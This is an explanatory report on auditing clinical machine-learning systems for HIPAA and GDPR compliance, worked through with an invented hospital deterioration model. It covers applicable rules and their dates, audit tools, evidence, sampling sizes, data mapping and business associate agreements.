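# Auditing clinical machine-learning systems for compliance with HIPAA and GDPR

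## What HIPAA and GDPR require, and what an outside auditor does

A clinical machine-learning system is software that has learned from past patients' records to estimate something about current patients, such as which patient on a ward is likely to need intensive care tonight. Hospitals and their suppliers usually need many patient records to build such a system, and more every day to run it. Two bodies of law govern most of this use of records. The United States has the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under it. The European Union has the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR.

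An outside auditor checks whether a system, and the organisations that build and run it, comply with HIPAA and GDPR. The auditor reads contracts and policies, questions staff, tests the data and the model, and writes up findings. A finding is a documented conclusion, with evidence, that an organisation does not meet a named requirement. For example, an auditor may suspect that a supplier's engineers have access to too many records. This becomes a finding when the auditor can show who has access and which section of the regulation that access breaches.

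### How a clinical model uses patient data

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A US supplier sells a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within the next 24 hours. It trained the model on 400,000 admissions, 300,000 from a US hospital group and 100,000 from a German hospital. The model uses free-text nursing notes and 320 structured variables, which are items with their own field in the record, such as heart rate or a potassium result. It now runs at both sites, and the system pages a nurse when a patient's score passes a threshold. The supplier keeps the data from this daily use for 12 months "to improve the product".

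To train a model, the hospitals copy old patient records, and the developers label each one with its known outcome, such as an unexpected transfer to intensive care or a discharge home. An algorithm then goes through these records, called the training data, many times, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's scores come close to the outcomes. The trained model is a file of numbers rather than patient records, but it can retain traces of individual patients, and auditors have ways to look for them.

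The developers next validate the model on admissions it has not seen. They usually set some aside from the start, and careful developers also test the model on records from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training. This is also a good time to choose the alert threshold. A low threshold catches more of the patients who are getting worse but also sends nurses to many who are fine. The validation records belong to real patients, just as the training records do, but an auditor can easily overlook them because the model never learned from them.

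At deployment, a continuous feed replaces the one-off copy. The model receives vital signs, test results and notes as staff enter them; these are the live data. It returns a score, which is itself new information about a particular patient's health. The system's logs may hold the inputs, the scores and the pages it sent, so they are another store of patient data for the auditor to find.

Later, the hospital buys a new laboratory analyser or redesigns its charting screens, and the model's scores get worse. Morgan Lewis' *AI in Healthcare* (2026), a law firm's compliance checklist, warns against assuming that a system will work on day 300 as it did on day 1. It recommends contracts that specify who monitors performance and who retrains the model when the data shift. Retraining needs recent records with known outcomes, and the easiest source is the live data. Information that nurses recorded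 to care for a patient is then used to develop a product. The supplier keeps its 12-month store for this purpose, and the store causes much of the legal difficulty in the example.

Morgan Lewis also say that organisations often choose an AI system on business and technical grounds, and ask whether they had legal authority to use the data only after transferring it. Auditors should expect this mistake, and those who arrive at deployment have to examine a transfer that may have happened years earlier.

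### HIPAA

HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* lists three kinds of covered entity: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another), and providers that send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, a group that includes nearly every hospital that bills an insurer. A business associate is a contractor that handles patient information for a covered entity, and the two must have a written business associate agreement before any information moves. The law covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information that a covered entity or its business associate holds. In the example, the US hospital group is a covered entity, and the supplier is its business associate when it handles the group's records on the group's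 behalf.

The three sets of regulations that matter most to an auditor are in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR).

The Privacy Rule (Part 164, Subpart E) limits what an organisation may do with PHI without the patient's authorization. According to HHS, it also gives patients rights over their records, including the right to examine them, obtain a copy and request corrections. The rule limits most uses and disclosures to the minimum necessary for their purpose. HHS's *General Overview* explains that it does not replace state or other laws that give patients more protection, so a hospital can pass a HIPAA audit with no findings and still break state law.

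The Security Rule (Subpart C) covers only PHI in electronic form, which for a machine-learning system is practically all of it. An organisation must keep this information confidential, intact and available, guard against threats and misuse that it can reasonably anticipate, and ensure that its staff comply. It starts with a risk analysis, which HHS describes as an "accurate and thorough" assessment. The rule does not prescribe particular security products or settings. In choosing measures, an organisation may weigh its size, its technical infrastructure, the cost of a measure and the likelihood and seriousness of the risk. Some of the detailed specifications are "required" and others are "addressable", which people often misread as optional. An organisation may depart from an addressable specification only if the measure is not reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. It must then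 write down why, and adopt an alternative where a reasonable one exists. An auditor who finds an addressable control missing therefore checks whether the organisation recorded a reason, and whether that reason is sound, before reporting a finding.

The Breach Notification Rule (Subpart D) applies when someone has acquired, seen, used or disclosed PHI in a way the Privacy Rule does not permit. The covered entity must notify the patients and HHS, and in some cases the media. A business associate must notify the covered entity.

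Until 2009, a supplier was responsible for security only under its contract with the hospital. The HITECH Act of that year applied the Security Rule's safeguards, and the penalties for breaching them, directly to business associates, and HHS added this change to its regulations in 2013. The regulator can therefore penalize the supplier in the example for its own breaches.

HHS published an amended Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A January 2025 proposal to tighten the Security Rule has not become law, though the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) said in July that some version of it probably would.

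### GDPR

GDPR applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing means almost anything done with that data, including collecting, storing, consulting, altering, combining and erasing it. Every stage of a model's life that involves personal data is therefore processing, including the months when live data is only stored on the supplier's disk. Health data belongs to a specially protected category. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The German hospital is a controller. It is less clear whether the supplier is only its processor, because "to improve the product" sounds like the supplier's own purpose.

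Article 5 contains seven principles, and much of the rest of the regulation elaborates on them. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent to the person concerned. Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" (as quoted in *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's regulator, the IDPC) and must not then use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that treats a patient in March and supplies the record for training in June must therefore be able to explain how the second use is compatible with the first. Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs, so someone should be able to justify the 320 variables and the notes. The data must also be accurate. Storage limitation forbids keeping them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires,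 so the 12 months are also open to question. The principle of integrity and confidentiality covers security.

The seventh principle, accountability, is the most useful to an auditor. Hellenic DPA's *The accountability principle*, from the Greek regulator, explains that the controller must comply with the other six and be able to prove it at any time. If the German hospital cannot produce a reason for sending the nursing notes, an auditor can record a finding without first showing that the notes were unnecessary. HIPAA also has documentation duties, but they apply to particular policies and assessments. The Security Rule requires organisations to keep the relevant papers for six years. *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, notes that the duty to prove compliance falls on the controller alone, while the other principles bind processors as well.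 It gives the maximum fine for breaching the principles as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European text may change as well. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments had agreed their position on amendments in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The governments still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, and until then the existing regulation applies.

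### Where the two laws part

HIPAA regulates certain organisations and their contractors, while GDPR regulates any use of personal data within its reach, with a few exceptions such as purely household activity. For example, a heart rate on the US hospital's monitor is PHI, but HIPAA does not cover the same reading on a fitness app that works for no hospital or insurer. In Germany, GDPR covers both readings.

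Whether GDPR applies depends on where the organisation or the patient is, not on the patient's nationality. Because the German hospital is established in the EU, GDPR covers what it does with its patients' data even if the computing takes place on a server in Ohio. GDPR protects an American tourist who breaks a hip in Germany, and HIPAA protects a German who breaks one in the United States. The 100,000 German admissions are not PHI, because they did not come from a covered entity, even if the supplier stores them on the same disk as the 300,000 American ones. An auditor can therefore sort the records by country, but cannot divide the model that way, because training fitted one set of parameters to all 400,000 admissions.

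Each law also excludes data that meet its own standard for not identifying people, and a dataset can meet one standard without meeting the other. Under HIPAA, data that meet either of two legal tests count as de-identified and are no longer PHI. GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which no one can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. If names are replaced with codes and the key is kept elsewhere, the data are only pseudonymised and remain personal data under GDPR.

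A smaller difference is that HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, while GDPR does not cover the data of the dead, although member states may make their own rules. This matters particularly for a deterioration model because some of the patients in its dataset will have died.

### Who the auditors are

Some outside auditors are regulators, who can compel cooperation. In the United States, the regulator is the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS. OCR interprets and enforces the Privacy Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, and also enforces the other two rules. In the European Union, the regulators are national data protection authorities. Germany has one at the federal level and others in its states. GDPR gives these authorities the power to access personal data and premises, though member states may adapt that power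 to protect professional secrecy, which in a hospital includes medical confidentiality.

An independent assessor sees only what the client agrees to show. Hospitals and suppliers hire assessors partly because the Security Rule requires them to evaluate their own security periodically, and an outside firm may do this for them. Some of these firms issue certificates, but HHS does not recognise any of them. HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* states that no standard in the Security Rule requires certification, that a private certificate does not relieve anyone of a legal obligation, and that HHS may still find a violation afterwards. A "HIPAA certified" badge on a supplier's website shows at most that someone once carried out an assessment. The report behind it may be worth reading if it is recent and covers the system in question.

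GDPR provides for official certification under Article 42. It covers processing operations, so the German hospital could not use a certificate for the supplier's hosting service to learn how the supplier trained the model. According to ISW Legal's *Article 42 Certification*, certification is voluntary, lasts for up to three years, can be renewed, and does not reduce the holder's own responsibility. Certification bodies use criteria that regulators have approved. In December 2024, for example, the EDPB, the board on which the national authorities sit, issued an opinion on one company's criteria for a European Data Protection Seal. A US supplier might well find certification useful too, because a company outside GDPR's reach can use an approved scheme to show that it has safeguards for data it receives from Europe, provided that it makes binding commitments to apply them.

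The remaining outside auditor is the customer. A hospital that sends patient records to a supplier has good reason to check what happens to them, and HHS states in *Instead of entering into a contract, can business associates self-certify* (2002) that a certificate cannot replace a contract. Article 28 of GDPR requires the contract with a processor to allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor it appoints. HIPAA requires a business associate to make its books and records available to HHS but gives the hospital no equivalent right, so a US hospital can inspect the supplier only as far as their contract allows.

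## Planning the audit: rules in force, evidence and sampling

An auditor begins by writing down the audit criteria, which are the requirements for judging the system. Each criterion needs the exact provision, its legal status and the dates when it starts and stops applying. The dates matter because the auditor has to judge each activity by the law in force when it happened. The German hospital may have sent the records of its 100,000 admissions to the supplier years ago, so the law that applies to that transfer may differ from the law that applies to last night's scores.

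### Which rules apply on which date

Only law that is already binding can support a finding, which excludes proposals and rules that a regulator has adopted but that do not apply yet. Guidance helps the auditor interpret a provision by showing how the regulator reads it, but the finding must cite the provision itself. Older checklists may also include rules that are no longer in force. For example, HHS changed the Privacy Rule in 2024 to protect information about reproductive health care, but a Texas federal court struck down most of that change in June 2025, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

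On 5 December 2026, the list for the deterioration model would include these entries:

| Rule or document | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, present text | Binding | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| Security Rule, present text | Binding | Last amended in 2013 |
| Privacy Rule, present text | Binding | Changed parts apply until 19 July 2027 |
| Revised privacy notices covering addiction-treatment records | Binding | Due by 16 February 2026 |
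| Amended Privacy Rule | Adopted, not yet applicable | Takes effect 19 January 2027; compliance due 19 July 2027 |
| Stricter Security Rule | Proposal | Proposed January 2025; HHS aims to finish in July 2027 |
| Amendments to GDPR | Proposal | Governments agreed their position in October 2026 |
| 2024 reproductive-health changes to the Privacy Rule | Mostly struck down | June 2025 |
| OCR's audit protocol | Guidance | July 2018 |

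HHS gives organisations six months to comply after the amended Privacy Rule takes effect, so the rule has separate effective and compliance dates. One of its changes cuts the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, an article from a compliance directory, gives 19 July 2027 as the date by which hospitals must meet the new limit. The US hospital group would therefore comply if it took 25 days to answer a request in March 2027, but the auditor should record a finding if it took that long in September 2027 without claiming an extension.

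Secondary sources do not always agree on such dates. A checklist on the same website, HIPAA Path's *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*, gives 18 January and 17 July, which are the dates reached by counting 60 days from publication and then another 180. But GAO gives 19 January as the effective date, and Gayed's (2026) *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* gives the later pair. A two-day difference will rarely change a finding, but an auditor can avoid the problem by copying dates from the official text.

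A more serious mistake concerns the proposed Security Rule. In May 2026, Medcurity's *2026 HIPAA Security Rule Update*, a web page from a compliance supplier, described the rule as "finalized text" that OCR was already citing in settlements, but further down listed it as "expected to be finalized in May 2026". The page gave 6 January 2025 as the date of the final rule, but that is when HHS published the proposal. In its digest for the week of 8 June, Medcurity (2026) again treated the rule as a proposal.

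HHS did not finish the rule in May. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that HHS moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) notes that dates on the federal regulatory agenda are only an agency's stated intentions, so the new date is not a commitment.

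An auditor who relied on the supplier's page could have reported breaches of a rule that had only been proposed. For example, the proposal would end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" specifications, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Encryption is addressable today, so an unencrypted database does not by itself breach the current rule. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable, so it would also be a mistake to treat the delay as a break from enforcement.

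Experienced lawyers also guess wrong about pending rules. In July 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine inferred that HHS would leave the 15-day limit out of the amended Privacy Rule because HHS was planning a separate proposal on the subject, but HHS included the limit in November.

Auditors can answer most questions about a rule's status from the official journals. Each rule in the US *Federal Register* is labeled near the top as proposed or final, and the online Code of Federal Regulations shows the text now in force. For EU law, the auditor checks the *Official Journal* for the date from which a regulation applies, which can be much later than the date it enters into force. GDPR entered into force in May 2016 but did not apply until two years later. An auditor may tell a client about a coming rule, as long as the report keeps that advice separate from the findings.

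### Published audit tools

Several regulators and researchers have published questions that an auditor can reuse. For HIPAA, the main source is HHS's *Audit Protocol* (2018), which OCR wrote for its own audits. Its 180 elements are arranged by rule and provision, and each sets out what to examine for one or more requirements. This arrangement makes it easy to connect a question to a legal duty, and so to write a finding.

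The protocol has no separate questions about training data or trained models, so the auditor has to adapt the general ones. For the question on the organisation's risk analysis, the auditor of the deterioration model should also ask whether the analysis covers the training copy, the model file and the supplier's 12-month store. The protocol is also out of date in places. HHS still presents the July 2018 version as current, but The National Law Review reports that every covered entity had to revise its privacy notice by February 2026 to cover certain uses of addiction-treatment records.

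The EDPB has commissioned tools that deal with AI directly. In June 2024 it presented an auditing checklist, which Piedrahíta-Vélez, Cortés and Cortés describe in *Responsible AI in Healthcare*. The auditor first completes a model card, a structured description of the model and its documentation, and then a system map, which shows how the model fits into the technical system and the decisions around it. The auditor then identifies where bias could enter and tests for it. An optional final stage looks for problems that appear only in real use, for instance by interviewing users. The checklist is a good way to learn how an unfamiliar system works. However, Piedrahíta-Vélez and colleagues note that it concentrates on bias and on the stages before and after the model's own processing. An auditor will need other tests to find out whether the deterioration model reveals patients' records.

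Some of those appear in *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a chapter of training material that the EDPB also commissioned. It includes the 86 "threat cards" of a project called PLOT4ai, each with a question and some recommendations. The cards cover subjects such as re-identification, attacks that infer facts about people from a model, and poor monitoring. The chapter explicitly covers technology and leaves legal compliance to data protection officers and other legal experts. For example, the card on whether a running model can keep receiving data gives advice on preparing messy inputs such as free text. For the supplier's 12-month store, the harder problem is the legal one of whether the supplier may use those data for development at all.

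The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has an AI audit framework that combines guidance on AI and data protection, a risk toolkit for organisations and procedures for the ICO's own auditors. It connects technical risks to legal duties more closely than the threat cards do, and the guidance discusses attacks that recover personal data from models. The framework does not address HIPAA, and the ICO wrote it for UK law, which began as a copy of GDPR but was amended by Parliament in 2025. An auditor in Germany can use its questions but has to cite GDPR in the findings.

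UMAPER is the only one of these tools designed specifically for medical AI. Piedrahíta-Vélez and colleagues built it from a systematic review, an analysis of regulations and existing audit guides, and interviews with experts. Its legal basis is GDPR and the EU's AI Act, so it too leaves out HIPAA. They designed it for projects that follow their own development method, the Medical Data Lifecycle, in which developers produce documents at each stage for an auditor to check. At the selection stage, for example, developers explain in a report why they chose each set of data, and the auditor can use this report to check data minimisation. A supplier that never used this method may have no such report, in which case UMAPER works better as a list of documents that ought to exist than as a procedure to follow.

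For the example system, an auditor could sensibly use OCR's protocol for the American records, the ICO's questions with GDPR citations for the German records, and the threat cards for the technical tests.

### How OCR has used its protocol

A hospital may tell an auditor that it has already passed an OCR audit. The value of that result depends on what OCR examined, and *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) suggests that this was usually very little. In the period reviewed, 2016 to 2020, OCR audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, all in 2016 and 2017 and all by reviewing documents remotely. It also planned some comprehensive visits but never made them.

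OCR's audits covered only eight of the protocol's 180 elements, and no single audit covered all eight. Two of them, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. Three concerned privacy notices and patients' access to their records, and three concerned breach notification. OCR examined no physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could do well in an audit without anyone checking who could open its patient database or whether the system logged their access.

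OCR also did little about what it found, opening only three follow-up reviews after identifying serious problems at more than 70 organisations. OCR replied that it lacked money and staff, had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and could notside-step an organisation's choice to pay a penalty rather than agree to a corrective plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that an organisation that pays a penalty must still comply with the law. This seems right, and it matters to a hospital's own auditor because a past settlement does not show that anyone fixed the problem.

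The Inspector General made four recommendations. Its tracking page now lists three as implemented, including the one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards. In July 2026, the Inspector General closed the fourth, on making organisations correct deficiencies promptly, as unimplemented.

It is less clear how many audits OCR has carried out since. HHS announced on its audit page a 2024–2025 round covering 50 organisations and the Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. HIPAA Journal reports that Tim Noonan, an OCR deputy director, said the round started in December 2024. Yet OCR told Congress in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024 that it had started no audits that year because it lacked the money. OCR may have announced the round in December and begun the work later. In any case, 50 organisations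 are a tiny share of those that HIPAA covers.

Most of OCR's enforcement comes from complaints and reported breaches, and it has concentrated on risk analysis. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements involving inadequate risk analyses from January to August 2025, followed by a six-month gap. In April 2026, OCR announced four more after ransomware attacks that together affected over 427,000 people, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026). Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, observes that settlements have slowed considerably overall. Even so, OCR knows how to identify a supplier that has never assessed the risks to its training data.

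### What evidence to ask for

The auditor sends a written request before the first visit. OCR's own experience is a useful guide to what belongs in it. In its report on breaches in 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights named the areas most in need of improvement as risk analysis, risk management, reviews of system activity, the controls that record this activity, and authentication. A machine-learning system needs some additions. For the deterioration model, the request would ask the hospitals and the supplier for:

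- the contracts between them, with every amendment, and a list of the supplier's subcontractors
- an inventory of every place that holds patient data, including training and validation copies, live data, logs, backups and test systems
- a record of each transfer, with its date, the number of admissions and the person who approved it
- the code that selected the 400,000 admissions, and the reasons for using the notes and each of the 320 variables
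- the method for removing or replacing names, any expert's report on it, and the name of whoever holds the key to the codes
- every version of the HIPAA risk analysis and the DPIA, GDPR's written risk assessment, with the plans that followed from them
- the model's version history and validation results, and a test copy that the auditor can query
- a list of all accounts that can open patient data, the access logs, and proof that someone reviews them
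- the privacy notices, and the log of patients' requests with the replies
- the deletion schedule, the deletion logs and the record of security incidents

The auditor should ask when each document was written and check the answer against file histories or emails. Some internal audit methods, such as Google's SMACTR, described by Piedrahíta-Vélez and colleagues, allow an auditor to have developers write missing documentation retrospectively. This can help everyone understand the system, but a risk analysis written after launch is not evidence that the supplier assessed the risks beforehand.

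HIPAA and GDPR also apply to an outside assessor who reads patient records. A US hospital needs a business associate agreement with the assessor, and the German hospital needs to settle the assessor's role under GDPR. Inspecting records on the client's own system is usually better than taking copies away.

Some kinds of evidence deserve more weight than others. Suppose the supplier claims to delete live data after 12 months. A policy that says so is the weakest evidence because it shows only what the supplier intended. A contract is somewhat stronger because the supplier has a reason to honour it, but it does not show that anyone deleted anything. An engineer may say in an interview that a deletion program runs on the first of each month. This is evidence of practice, though the engineer may be mistaken or may be describing how things ought to work. A deletion log is stronger, provided that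 the people whose work it records cannot edit it. The auditor's own test is the strongest evidence. If the auditor searches the store for its oldest record and finds one from 19 months ago, the other evidence matters little.

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. Where the law requires a document, such as a written business associate agreement, the document is the best evidence. A test may cover only one database on one afternoon. Interviews often reveal things that no log contains, such as an engineer copying a month of records to a laptop to fix a fault.

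### How many records to check

A computer can check some requirements on every record, so these need no sampling. For example, one search finds the oldest date in the 12-month store. Other checks need a person to read the records. If the supplier says it removed patients' names from the nursing notes, software will catch many of the names the supplier missed, but someone has to read notes to find the rest. Reading the notes of all 400,000 admissions is impractical, so the auditor reads a sample and has to decide how large it should be.

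Let *p* be the share of admissions whose notes still contain a name. If the auditor picks one admission at random, the chance that it is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random admissions are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the defect rate were really 1% or more, an entirely clean result would happen no more than 5% of the time:

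(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

With *p* = 0.01, this gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 admissions. If all 299 are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of admissions are defective. For small rates, dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean admissions needed | That share of 400,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20,000 |
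| 1% | 299 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 400 |

The last column shows how much reassurance a clean sample gives. After reading 299 admissions and finding no names, the auditor still cannot rule out that names remain in the notes of more than 3,000 admissions. The formula assumes that the reader notices every name. A reader who misses one defective admission in five would need 373 clean admissions to support the same conclusion.

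The auditor must set the sample size and the passing rule in advance. If one of the 299 admissions contains a name, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The auditor cannot then replace that admission or keep sampling until 299 in a row are clean. A plan that allows one defect needs 473 admissions to support the 1% claim. Even one name may also break a legal requirement, whatever the rate, and in that case the sample helps to estimate how widespread the problem is.

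The formula holds only if the auditor draws the records at random, because only then does each draw have a chance *p* of finding a defect. Suppose the supplier cleaned the American notes properly but forgot the German ones, leaving a quarter of all admissions defective. If its file lists the American admissions first and the auditor reads the first 299, all of them will be clean. A random sample of 299 would have practically no chance of missing the problem. Letting the supplier choose "typical" records is even worse, because it may choose those it has already checked.

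A random sample can also include too few admissions from one country. A sample of 299 admissions from the combined file would include only about 75 from Germany, and 75 admissions without defects support a defect rate below roughly 4%, not 1%. Since the auditor has to reach separate conclusions under HIPAA and GDPR, it is better to draw 299 admissions from each country. The auditor should sample admissions rather than individual notes, because 20 notes about one patient tend to share the same faults.

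The Inspector General's review shows how a sample can limit what a review can conclude. Its staff read 30 of OCR's 207 audit reports, and all 30 covered hospitals and health systems, so they cannot show how OCR treated the 41 business associates. The finding about eight elements is more reliable because it concerns the design of the whole programme.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor compares the supplier's count of admissions with the hospitals' records of what they sent, because a sample cannot include admissions missing from the supplier's list. The auditor then numbers the list, generates random numbers without the supplier's help, and watches as staff retrieve the matching records. Keeping the list and the random numbers lets another auditor repeat the selection.

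## Tracing patient data and settling who is responsible for it

A data map lists every place that holds patient data and how the data got there. An auditor needs one because an organisation can't protect or delete copies it has forgotten. Neither HIPAA nor GDPR uses the term, but HIPAA's risk analysis has to cover all the electronic PHI an organisation holds, and Article 30 of GDPR requires a written record of processing. Both are hard to do properly without a map.

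### Drawing the map

The auditor does better to start from the hospital's record system than from the supplier's diagram of how the product works. The supplier's engineers usually have such a diagram, but it leaves out what people did with the data while they were building the product. The auditor asks the hospital's IT staff for every account and interface that can read the record system, then traces where the data went from each one until there are no further copies. For each copy, the auditor needs to record what data it contains, which company runs the storage, what the data is used for, which contract covers it, and the dates of the oldest and newest records.

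If the supplier rents its servers from a cloud host, a first map of the deterioration model might look like this:

| Place | Patient data in it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Record systems | Full records | Each hospital |
| Export files | The 400,000 admissions as sent | Hospitals and supplier |
| Training and validation sets | 320 variables, notes and outcomes | Supplier, on the cloud host |
| Model file | Parameters, possibly with traces of patients | Supplier, on the cloud host |
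| Scoring server and its logs | Live data, scores and pages sent | Supplier, on the cloud host |
| 12-month store | Live data from both sites | Supplier, on the cloud host |
| Backups | Copies of most of the above | Cloud host |

Backups need their own row because they outlast the originals. If the supplier deletes live data after 12 months but keeps each backup for 90 days, a record can survive for about 15 months.

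Most of the copies of patient data that people forget are by-products of development. Clinicians may have labelled outcomes in a spreadsheet, known as an annotation file, and pasted passages from the notes beside their labels. Data scientists work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, so a saved notebook may display the first 20 rows of a patient table. If someone stores the notebook in the team's code repository, deleting the table from the latest version leaves it in the earlier ones. The training program may also cache features, the values it calculates from the records, such as the change in potassium over six hours. Even if a cache contains no names, the hospital can easily match it to patients if it includes admission numbers.

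Sending patient data to an outside language model creates another copy of it. If the supplier uses such a model to shorten nursing notes before scoring, every prompt contains part of a patient's record, and the company that runs the model may store it. An engineer may also paste a faulty record into a chatbot to ask why a program crashed. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), OCR identified the exposure of PHI without a business associate agreement as a key risk of AI. The firm suggests keeping an inventory of AI tools. The auditor should compare this inventory with expense claims and network traffic, since staff may not register tools they started using on their own.

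### Testing the map

A data map drawn from interviews contains only what people remember. The auditor can check it against three kinds of record, each with its own gaps.

The first is the storage inventory, which is best taken from the cloud host's bill because the bill includes every disk and database the supplier pays for, even those whose owner has left. The auditor asks for an explanation of each item on the bill that is missing from the map. The bill does not cover data on laptops or in an account that an employee opened with a personal card.

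Access logs show which accounts opened the data and when. The auditor looks for bulk downloads and for accounts that belong to programs rather than people, since either may copy the data elsewhere. The Security Rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021), requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly. If the supplier has no procedure for this review, the auditor can report that as a finding without reading any logs. Many systems delete their logs after a few months, so an empty result for 2023 may only mean that they were deleted.

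Network records list the connections between machines, with the times, addresses and amounts of data. They rarely show the content, but they can reveal an undisclosed recipient. If the scoring server sends two gigabytes every night to an address belonging to a company nobody has mentioned, someone has to explain the transfer. Network records don't capture data carried out on a USB stick.

The auditor can also trace individual patients' data by searching for a few real admission numbers in every data store, including the code repository. Another method is to enter an invented patient with a very unusual surname and search for that surname a week later. The invented patient has to go into the live feed for the test to be useful, so the hospital must agree beforehand and make sure that no nurse responds to the alerts. This test finds only copies made after the invented patient was entered, whereas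 searching for old admission numbers can also find copies from the original training.

### When a supplier is a business associate

Once the map shows who holds which data, the auditor can work out each organisation's legal role. Under HIPAA, a supplier becomes a business associate through the work it does for a covered entity. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists data analysis and quality assurance among the kinds of work that count. A supplier that scores the US hospital group's patients is therefore a business associate even without a signed agreement, and the auditor would report the missing agreement as a finding.

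The same applies to companies further down the chain. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services* explains that a cloud host that stores PHI for a covered entity or its contractor is a business associate, even if the data is encrypted and the host has no key. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions an OCR settlement with an organisation that had stored the PHI of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a business associate agreement. The hospital needs an agreement only with the supplier, and the supplier needs one with the cloud host and one with the language model company. However, a cloud host that receives only de-identified data is not a business associate, according to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*. A supplier that relies on this exception has to show that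 the data met HIPAA's de-identification test before the host received it.

Section 164.504(e) of the Privacy Rule sets out what a business associate agreement must contain. HHS counts ten terms. The agreement must:

- set out which uses and disclosures of PHI it permits and requires
- forbid all others, except those required by law
- require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule
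- make the supplier report breaches and any use the contract does not allow
- make the supplier provide PHI when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures
- hold the supplier to the Privacy Rule when it carries out one of the hospital's own duties
- open the supplier's relevant books and practices to HHS
- require the return or destruction of all PHI when the contract ends, if feasible
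- bind subcontractors to the same restrictions
- let the hospital end the contract if the supplier violates a material term

Checking that all ten are present takes a few minutes. The permitted uses need more care, because HHS's sample agreement lets the parties refer only to "the services set forth in Service Agreement", and the auditor must then read that second contract to learn what the supplier may do. The data map helps with return or destruction, since the supplier must account for the annotation files, notebooks and caches as well as the main database when the contract ends. If it cannot feasibly return or destroy something, such as a record inside an old backup, it must keep protecting it and may use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible.

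A supplier may produce a data use agreement instead. This is enough if the hospital sent the data for its own health care operations and sent only a limited data set, which has names and other direct identifiers removed. Free-text nursing notes make the agreement hard to rely on, because data with even one surname in a note is not a limited data set.

If the hospital knows of a pattern of activity by which the supplier materially breaches the agreement, it must take reasonable steps to stop the breach and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. An audit report can give the hospital this knowledge, so a hospital that does not act on the report may be in breach itself.

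### What a business associate may do for itself

A business associate may use PHI only as its agreement permits or the law requires, and HHS can penalize it directly for any other use. The agreement cannot authorize anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do, with two exceptions. It may let the business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration" and for data aggregation, which means combining PHI from several covered entities for analyses that relate to their health care operations.

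Suppliers who want to develop products with PHI tend to rely on one of these exceptions, but it is uncertain how far they extend. Morgan Lewis (2014) wrote that the rules on data mining by business associates were "not always clear", and in their 2026 checklist they still advise particular attention to both clauses. Running the supplier's own accounts and security checks clearly counts as management and administration. Developing a new product for other customers is much harder to describe that way, since the rule allows only uses that are necessary for the supplier's management and administration.

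Suppliers also try to avoid the limits by de-identifying the data first. This can be legitimate, because HIPAA does not restrict what anyone does with de-identified data. But de-identifying PHI is a use of PHI, as HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains, so the supplier may do it only if the agreement authorises it. A subcontractor cannot have more freedom than the supplier. For example, HHS says in commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* that a contractor cannot let its subcontractor de-identify PHI if the hospital's agreement does not let the contractor do so.

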